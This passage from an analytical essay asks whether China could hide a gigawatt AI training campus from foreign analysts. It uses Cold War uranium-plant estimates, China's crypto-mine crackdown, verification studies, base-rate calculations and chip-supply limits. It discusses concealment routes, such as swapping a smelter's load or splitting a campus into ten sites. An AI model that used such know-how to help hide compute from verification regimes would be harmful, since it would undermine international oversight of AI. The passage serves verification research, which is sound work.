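The transformer count may also have been right when the pictures were taken, but it was soon out of date. If 38 transformers shared 100 MW equally, two could supply only about 5 MW, enough for test runs. The rest must have arrived within about a year. The plant looked complete from outside when a plane photographed it again in September 1963, according to a State Department memorandum (Hughes (1964), in *The Chinese Test*). Analysts nevertheless judged that it wasn't operating.

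This judgment led the CIA to discount much more direct evidence. In August 1964, satellite pictures showed that a test site at Lop Nor, in western China, could be ready in about two months. In *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), the CIA acknowledged that it would be odd to prepare a test site without a nearly finished bomb. It still concluded that a test would probably come after the end of the year, because it believed China lacked the material. China exploded its first bomb on October 16, seven weeks after the estimate.

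Analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium. They thought they had found a plutonium reactor at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, which made China's plutonium work look more advanced than its uranium work. But Zhang lists China's plutonium reactors at Jiuquan and Guangyuan, and the first of them didn't start until 1966. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, reports that technical information gathered by the US Air Force revealed that the bomb used uranium. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, summarize a diary entry in which Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the surprise.

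The agencies then had to explain where the uranium had come from. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Assessment of the Chicom Ability to Produce and Deliver Nuclear Weapons* (1964) suggests that Lanzhou might have worked in batches, which could have produced at least 20 kg a year despite its few stages. A U-2 flew over the plant on January 8, 1965, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Documents tell of US aerial spying around the world* (2002), but censors removed the findings. A month later, in *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), the CIA still considered it most likely that Lanzhou had only partly enriched the uranium and that a second, electromagnetic process had completed the enrichment.

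Electricity was more useful for judging whether China had a second diffusion plant. Hughes couldn't rule one out from photographs, but found that its demand of about 100 MW would be hard to reconcile with what was known of the Chinese grid. This doubt was correct, since Zhang dates the start of China's second diffusion plant to 1970. Hughes also noted that an electromagnetic plant could go undetected.

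The Lanzhou estimate failed because analysts were wrong about what a plant of that size could produce. Someone could make the same mistake with an AI campus by correctly measuring it at 300 MW and concluding that nobody could train a frontier model there.

### China's search for cryptocurrency mines

A cryptocurrency mine is a room or building full of computers that earn digital coins by solving numerical puzzles and, like AI servers, run day and night. China began a crackdown on these mines in May 2021, partly because officials blamed their electricity use for a surge in illicit coal mining, according to Fortune's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021). CoinDesk (2021) reported that in June State Grid's headquarters told its provincial companies to clear out cryptocurrency mines that used the national grid.

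Unlike Reeves, State Grid could read each customer's meter. A small mine is hard to detect in published statistics that cover a whole city, but easier to detect at a meter that covers one building. A university department whose power use doubles and no longer falls at night is easy to notice. According to The Block's *China's escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021), agencies and state companies looked for abnormal power use and also traced the internet addresses of hidden mines. The addresses helped show what the electricity was used for, which meter readings can't do.

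The reported results are mostly counts of internet addresses, so the number of separate mines is uncertain. Forkast reports that Zhejiang identified 4,699 addresses involved in mining and linked 183 of them to 78 state-owned entities. Inspectors then raided 20 of these entities and found 14 that were mining deliberately. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021) reports that neighboring Jiangsu found about 4,500 addresses, a fifth of them at public institutions.

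Tom's Hardware's *China Discovered More Cryptocurrency Miners Stealing Electricity* reports that miners in Jiangsu used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 11 MW, or 2.4 kW per address, about what one mining machine uses. Jiangsu consumed about 710 TWh in 2021, so the mines accounted for about 0.01% of it, too little for an outsider to detect in the province's statistics. An AI campus drawing an average of 0.8 GW would use over 70 times as much as all the mines combined.

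Many mines escaped. Small operators made deals with factories to mix their load with a much larger one behind the same meter, The Block reports. An October report by CoinDesk (2021) says the first months of the crackdown had relatively little effect on mining with graphics cards, which was mainly for the currency Ethereum. It also mentions a government order to look for mines in state-funded big-data parks, where a building full of busy computers would attract little suspicion.

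Cambridge University researchers found that China still had 21% of the world's Bitcoin mining in December 2021, Fortune (2022) reports. If the worldwide network drew 10 to 15 GW then, China's share was 2 to 3 GW. Some miners used electricity from outside the public grid, and others hid their internet addresses behind proxy servers. The Cambridge figures depend on miners' internet addresses, so they could be much too high or much too low.

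The grid companies may have known about some of these gigawatts. Some officials may have known about mines and left them alone, particularly where power would otherwise go to waste. A miner in Xinjiang later told Reuters that much of the region's energy couldn't be transmitted elsewhere, and that new mining projects were under construction. A grid company may therefore be able to learn more from its records than it acts on or reports to Beijing.

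The grid company wouldn't need to search for a gigawatt AI campus, because the operator would have to apply for a connection, and the company would build or approve the substation and send a monthly bill. A foreign intelligence service that obtained those bills could list every customer of that size in the company's area, although some names might be false. Without the bills, an outsider has to rely on photographs and on statistics for whole prefectures or provinces.

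### The plants' share of their grids

The uranium plants used a much larger share of their country's electricity than an AI campus would. The table assumes that the Urals generated a sixth of the Soviet Union's electricity, which totaled about 235 TWh in 1958. It uses a total of about 56 TWh for China in 1964 and a load factor of 80% for the campus.

| Load | Average GW | Share of regional or local supply | Share of national supply |
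|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk, 1958–59 | 0.91 | 20% of the Urals | 3.4% |
| Lanzhou, 1964 | 0.1 | 40–50% of the city's power station | 1.6% |
| Mines found in Jiangsu, 2021 | 0.011 | 0.01% of the province | 0.001% |
| 1 GW campus in Inner Mongolia today | 0.8 | 1.4% of the region | 0.07% |
| 1 GW campus in Ulanqab today | 0.8 | 12% of the prefecture | 0.07% |
| 1 GW campus in Qingyang today | 0.8 | 70% of the prefecture's earlier use | 0.07% |

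A site in China today would have to draw about 40 GW to match Verkh Neyvinsk's share of national supply, and about 19 GW to match Lanzhou's. Hughes could therefore use the national grid as evidence against a second diffusion plant, but nobody could use it to rule out another gigawatt campus. The local shares are much closer, since a campus in Ulanqab would be over half as large relative to the prefecture as Verkh Neyvinsk was relative to the Urals. But Reeves knew his region's other large users, such as the aluminum plant at Kamensk with its own power station, whereas Ulanqab has dozens of data centers and many smelters.

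### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

Gas centrifuges use so little electricity that secret enrichment plants became nearly impossible to find by their power use. A centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, instead of forcing it through barriers as diffusion does. It uses about 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU), compared with 2,500 for diffusion. At those rates, the old diffusion plant at Lanzhou, which reached a capacity of 250,000 SWU a year before it closed at the end of 2000, would have drawn 71 MW. The first centrifuge plant on the same site, which according to Zhang opened in 2001 with twice the capacity, would need only about 3 MW.

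A small secret plant is even harder to notice from its power use. Lanzhou's early output was estimated at 136 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, and centrifuges could make that much with about 150 kilowatts, roughly what a large supermarket uses. Inspectors and intelligence agencies had to rely more on purchases of specialized parts, samples from the sites and informants.

More efficient chips could also make AI campuses harder to find by their power use, though probably more slowly. Epoch AI's doubling times for computing capacity and power at the largest sites imply that computing per watt grows by about 43% a year. At that rate, a fiftyfold improvement would take 11 years. China could get some of that improvement sooner by catching up with Nvidia. Rhodium Group's comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's systems implies that a Chinese developer with Nvidia's efficiency could replace a gigawatt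 campus with one of 400 MW.

The more important difference is that AI developers have so far used better chips to do more computing, and the power of their largest sites has kept rising. A bomb takes a fairly fixed amount of uranium, so a government that has enough can stop there and let its power use fall. If the trend in AI continues, a developer at the frontier will need a large and visible power supply. A developer that only wants to match today's models could use less power every year, because chips are improving and better training methods reduce the amount of computing needed.

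## How likely a search is to succeed: base rates and combined evidence

A foreign analyst who can't read the grid company's bills has to look for a secret campus by combining weaker clues, and most sites that match any one clue will be something else. In the example worked below, a search catches 90% of real campuses, but each site it flags has only a 4% chance of being one. If a flagged site also matches a second, independent clue, that chance rises to 69%. Chip supply also narrows the search, since on rough estimates China gets enough new AI chips each year to fill 0.4 to 2.6 GW of data centers.

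### Whether China could hide a gigawatt site

Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that outsiders probably wouldn't notice a giant AI campus in China. He called a gigawatt there "a drop in the bucket" because the country is always building power plants, substations and factories. He also said China could avoid adding any load at the site by closing an aluminum plant, filling the site with AI chips, and building other plants to replace the lost metal.

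Other researchers think a site this large would be hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call 100,000 H100s in one place "a large and likely detectable quantity". They put the chips' power draw at about 130 MW, and a gigawatt campus would draw more than seven times as much. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, also think a site with the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, though they can't rule out a hidden one. These judgments assume that someone is looking and that a large data center is recognizable from above because it has to get rid of its heat.

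Patel is right about the electricity data, at least nationally, where a gigawatt campus adds demand equal to about a twentieth of the typical forecast error. His comparison with Bitcoin is weaker. He cites an estimate that Bitcoin mines around the Three Gorges Dam once drew 10 GW, but miners usually spread such loads over many sites, so the estimate is evidence that the region could supply the power, not that one site could use it unnoticed.

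The aluminum plant he has in mind draws over 5 GW. At 13.5 MWh per tonne, it would make at least 3.2 million tonnes a year, or 7% of China's output, which seems more like several neighboring plants than one. But a smelter a third of that size, drawing 1.5 GW, would be large enough to hide a campus. If a campus with an average load of 0.8 GW replaced it, local electricity use would fall, and an analyst looking for a new load would not find one.

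Satellite images could still show the change. A gigawatt of chips needs something like 400 large outdoor chillers, whereas a smelter releases most of its heat through roof vents. Deliveries of alumina, about two million tonnes a year, would also stop. China's aluminum output is equivalent to about 45 smelters of this size, few enough for an analyst to compare old and new images of every one. But the analyst would have to think of checking smelters, since a search for new construction might well miss them.

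Patel thought China could build a gigawatt data center in six months. An analyst would still have some time to spot it, because the Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images are free, photograph the same place about every five days, or about 36 times in six months. Patel's fellow guest Jon Y, who makes videos about the chip industry, added that a single enormous site attracts attention and gives a rival one target to sabotage.

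A military base might be better cover than a smelter. Joe Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that a military complex near Beijing could hide a campus for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most kinds of work. He says a preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large computing facilities there, but that China would try to conceal any such evidence. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, and the same argument could apply to any closed site in the country. However, even an underground campus would have to release its heat somewhere.

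### What studies of AI agreements expect

Scher and Thiergart wrote about hidden data centers because countries might one day agree to limit AI development and want to check each other's compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways of checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper not yet peer reviewed, proposes six main ones. All these studies rely mainly on earlier literature, expert opinion and their own analysis. None of the researchers tried to find a hidden data center, so the table shows expert judgments rather than field test results.

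| Method | What the studies expect | Gaps they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Power data | May catch only large violations (Wasil and colleagues); needs the utility's cooperation (Koopmanschap and Barten) | Small sites blend in with other customers; a site could have its own power supply |
| Satellite images | High feasibility, ready within a year (Scher and Thiergart); reliable above 10 MW (Koopmanschap and Barten) | AI and ordinary data centers look alike; some sites may be underground |
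| Infrared images | High feasibility, ready within a year (Scher and Thiergart); "particularly promising" (Wasil and colleagues) | An operator could conceal the cooling |

Researchers disagree about whether a country could monitor a rival's electricity use without permission. Wasil and colleagues think it could, by stealing grid data or measuring activity on the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten expect to need the utility's help, which is the safer assumption for a search of all of China. The CIA did estimate a Soviet plant's power without Soviet help, but it already knew where the plant was.

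A gigawatt is a hundred times the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to work reliably. They cite a 2023 estimate that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW (70% confidence interval). That range may be too low, because *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China alone had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023, plus 60 intelligent computing centers. China's official definition of a large data center starts at about 7.5 MW, so some of these would be below 10 MW, but probably not most.

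The 10 MW threshold comes from a single test. A classifier built by researcher Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis. A detection rate also doesn't measure how many factories and warehouses the classifier would flag by mistake, which matters just as much in a national search.

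Koopmanschap and Barten explain the threshold well. A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling equipment, such as towers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. This contrast doesn't help identify a gigawatt campus, because its buildings are large. An analyst would have to recognize the campus by how much cooling equipment it has.

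Wasil and colleagues favor infrared because heat is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature barely changes all day, because the chips inside run constantly. But smelters also run day and night, and much of a campus's heat leaves as warm air, which thermal satellites barely detect. Scher and Thiergart's high rating for the method means that a government could start using it soon, not that it would often find a campus.

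Baker and colleagues are the most skeptical. They treat satellite, infrared and public information as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. But they point out that hiding a site costs more and usually involves more people, any of whom might talk. Public credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the people who built the data centers. These numbers could shrink as AI systems take over engineering work, but a gigawatt campus would still need builders and maintenance staff.

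### A base-rate calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that China has 1,000 candidate sites and exactly one of them is a secret gigawatt campus. Hanso's figures add up to 693 data centers, so 1,000 seems a realistic size for such a list. Suppose also that the search has a 90% chance of flagging the campus and a 2% chance of flagging each other site by mistake.

On average, the search flags 0.9 real campuses and 20 other sites (2% of 999). The chance that a flagged site is the campus is therefore 0.9 ÷ 20.9, or about 4%. This is easy to confuse with the 90% chance that the search flags the campus if it examines that site.

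A 4% chance is still useful, because the analyst now has about 21 sites to examine instead of 1,000. At $300 to $5,000 per image, sharp images of all 21 would cost roughly $6,000 to $105,000. The only mistake would be to announce the first flagged site as a discovery.

Suppose the analyst then finds a second clue, which is 50 times as likely to turn up at a real campus as at another site. The easiest way to add it is to use odds:

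final odds = starting odds × strength of clue 1 × strength of clue 2

A clue's strength is the chance of seeing it at a real campus divided by the chance of seeing it elsewhere. The search's strength is 90% ÷ 2%, or 45. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 45 and then by 50 gives about 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance.

The calculation assumes that a secret campus exists. If the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance of that, a site flagged by the first clue has a 0.4% chance of being the campus, and a site flagged by both clues has an 18% chance. Much of the disagreement about a suspicious site may therefore come from how likely people thought a secret campus was before anyone looked at the site.

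The same approach shows how much a search that finds nothing should change an analyst's estimate. An analyst who initially puts the probability of a secret campus at 50% should lower it to 9% if a search with a 90% chance of detecting one finds nothing. If concealment cuts the chance of detection to 50%, the estimate should fall only to 33%.

### When the clues are not independent

The step from 4% to 69% is correct only if the second clue is as rare among the 20 false alarms as among all the other candidates, and often it isn't. Suppose the search flags sites with a lot of outdoor cooling equipment, and the second clue is a warm spot in a thermal image. The false alarms would mostly be ordinary data centers and chemical plants, which have that equipment because they produce heat, so many of them would show warm spots too.

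In the table, every real campus shows the second clue, and the share of false alarms that also show it varies.

| False alarms that also show the second clue | Strength of the second clue | Chance that the site is the campus |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent clues) | 50 | 69% |
| 10% | 10 | 31% |
| 50% | 2 | 8% |
| 100% | 1 | 4% |

If half the false alarms are also warm, the thermal image raises the chance only from 4% to 8%. An analyst who assumed the clues were independent would be far too confident.

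News reports overlap in the same way. Several outlets covered the plan for more than 2 GW at Galaxy, but their articles count as one clue if they all go back to Envision's announcement. At Lanzhou, the cooling towers supported the CIA's estimate of the power supply but couldn't correct the agency's mistake about what the plant could produce.

Combining clues helps most when their false alarms have different causes. A chemical plant could look like an AI campus in a thermal image, but its operator would have no reason to buy thousands of AI chips. A chip dealer might buy them, but its warehouse wouldn't need hundreds of chillers. Finding both the heat and the chips at one address would be strong evidence, even if each clue were weak on its own.

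A campus can also be missing from several sources for the same reason. Suppose a commercial campus has a 70% chance of appearing in planning records and a 70% chance of appearing in the news. If these chances are independent, 9% of such campuses would appear in neither. But a government that classifies a project can keep it out of both. If it hides 30% of campuses this way and the rest appear in both sources, 30% would appear in neither, more than three times as many.

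### How chip supply narrows the search

After hearing about the aluminum plant, Dwarkesh Patel concluded that controlling Chinese AI would have to depend on chips. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers. They note that fewer than 20 factories are needed to make the world's AI chips, and that over 80% of data-center power went to non-AI computing in 2024. China can build halls and substations faster than it can fill the halls with chips, so the number of chips limits how many gigawatt campuses could be operating.

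Public estimates of that number are patchy, and most are over a year old. In June 2025 a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Patel said in 2024 that China was still legally importing more than a million H20s a year, but US or Chinese policy could cut that to zero. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024. The table uses 300,000 as the upper figure for smuggling and an assumed, rounded power figure for each type of chip.

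| Source | Chips a year | Power per chip with cooling, kW | GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production | 200,000–600,000 | 2 | 0.4–1.2 |
| Legal imports | 0–1,000,000 | 1 | 0–1.0 |
| Smuggling | 10,000–300,000 | 1.4 | 0.01–0.4 |
| Total | | | 0.4–2.6 |

A one-gigawatt campus would therefore need all of China's new chips for five months to two and a half years. A three-gigawatt campus would need them for at least 14 months. The table leaves out China's other chipmakers, and Huawei may have expanded faster than it planned, so the true total for 2026 could well be above 2.6 GW.

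The power needed to run the chips already in China is another check. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to China. Counted as H100-equivalents, these chips would need about 1.6 GW at the efficiency of H100s, 3.3 GW at the ratio of power to computing that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus, and about 8 GW at the ratio for Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, where the chips are probably weaker.

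About 1 GW of this is already at four known campuses: Horinger, Zhangbei, VNET's site and the first phase of Galaxy. That leaves 0.6 to 7 GW for all other AI data centers in China. There aren't enough chips for a secret gigawatt campus at the low end of that range, and even at the high end, one would take about a seventh of the remaining chips at a time when Chinese developers are short of them.

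Koopmanschap and Barten also use chip counts to estimate the maximum size of a hidden site anywhere in the world. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of the world's AI chips to an owner. At 1.4 kW each, a million chips would need 1.4 GW, so a hidden gigawatt campus would still be possible. A government could also exceed this limit by secretly using chips that a known company officially owns.

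Chip supply is most useful for ruling out large claims. Companies have signed agreements for more than 25 GW of IT power in Ulanqab, or at least 30 GW with cooling. Even if China's supply of AI chips were enough to fill 2.6 GW a year, filling that 30 GW would take the whole supply for more than 11 years. An analyst can therefore assume that few of these projects will be full AI campuses soon, but can't tell which ones from a national total, because it doesn't show where the chips are.

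### One 3 GW campus or ten 300 MW sites

A government with enough chips for 3 GW could spread them over ten sites. The table shows how that would look to an analyst. Each ratio is the electricity a site adds in a year divided by the typical unexplained variation, as in the earlier tests of Chinese statistics.

| Evidence | One 3 GW campus | Ten 300 MW sites, far apart |
|---|---|---|
| National electricity use | 0.16 | 0.16 for all ten |
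| Internet data services | 5.4 | 5.4 for all ten |
| Total use in a prefecture like Ulanqab | 3.5 | 0.35 for one site |
| Total use in a prefecture like Qingyang | 21 | 2.1 for one site |
| Grid connection | Several 500 kV circuits | A few 220 kV circuits at each site |
| Cooling | About 1,200 large chillers | About 120 at each site |
| Chips | 3 GW of hardware | The same, or more if training is less efficient |

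Splitting the campus hides it best in local electricity figures. The national total and the growth in data services stay the same.

Satellites should still be able to see the smaller sites, since each is 30 times the 10 MW threshold. Recognizing that they belong together is harder. A 300 MW site looks much like VNET's campus in Ulanqab, so an analyst who found one might reasonably take it for an ordinary commercial data center. If a search has an independent 90% chance of finding each site, it is almost certain to find at least one but has only a 35% chance of finding all ten. But ten sites could involve ten local governments and ten construction crews, which would create more chances for a leak.

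Ten sites are also useful for different work than one campus. They can run finished models for customers with little communication between sites, but training a single model requires them to exchange data often. Usually, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their changes after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, each exchange could involve sending two terabytes. This would take 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, and many chips might sit idle during that time.

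Researchers have reduced this problem by having sites exchange data less often or in smaller amounts. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, describes work at Google DeepMind that cut the required bandwidth by a factor of 100, which would reduce the wait in the example to 1.6 seconds. Clark points out that this kind of training undermines much AI policy, which assumes governments can control AI by watching large data centers. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious. They find good evidence from small experiments and expect the method to work at large scale too, but they call its future success unclear.

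Published figures for how much splitting training across sites raises its cost or lowers its efficiency are mostly guesses. Scher and Thiergart imagine spreading 100,000 H100s over 20 sites of about 6 MW each, and suggest that a government could easily afford a 30% increase in training cost, a figure they don't claim to have measured. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* cites a much more optimistic claim from Chinese media that a network linking data centers in 40 cities reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single site. Introl, a data-center contractor, notes that the claim still needs validation.

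The difference matters because China is short of chips. At 98% efficiency, ten sites would need 3.06 GW to match a 3 GW campus. If the 30% penalty were entirely extra computing, they would need 3.9 GW to finish in the same time. The additional 0.9 GW of chips would use up four months to more than two years of the country's estimated supply. The government could avoid buying them by letting the training run take 30% longer.
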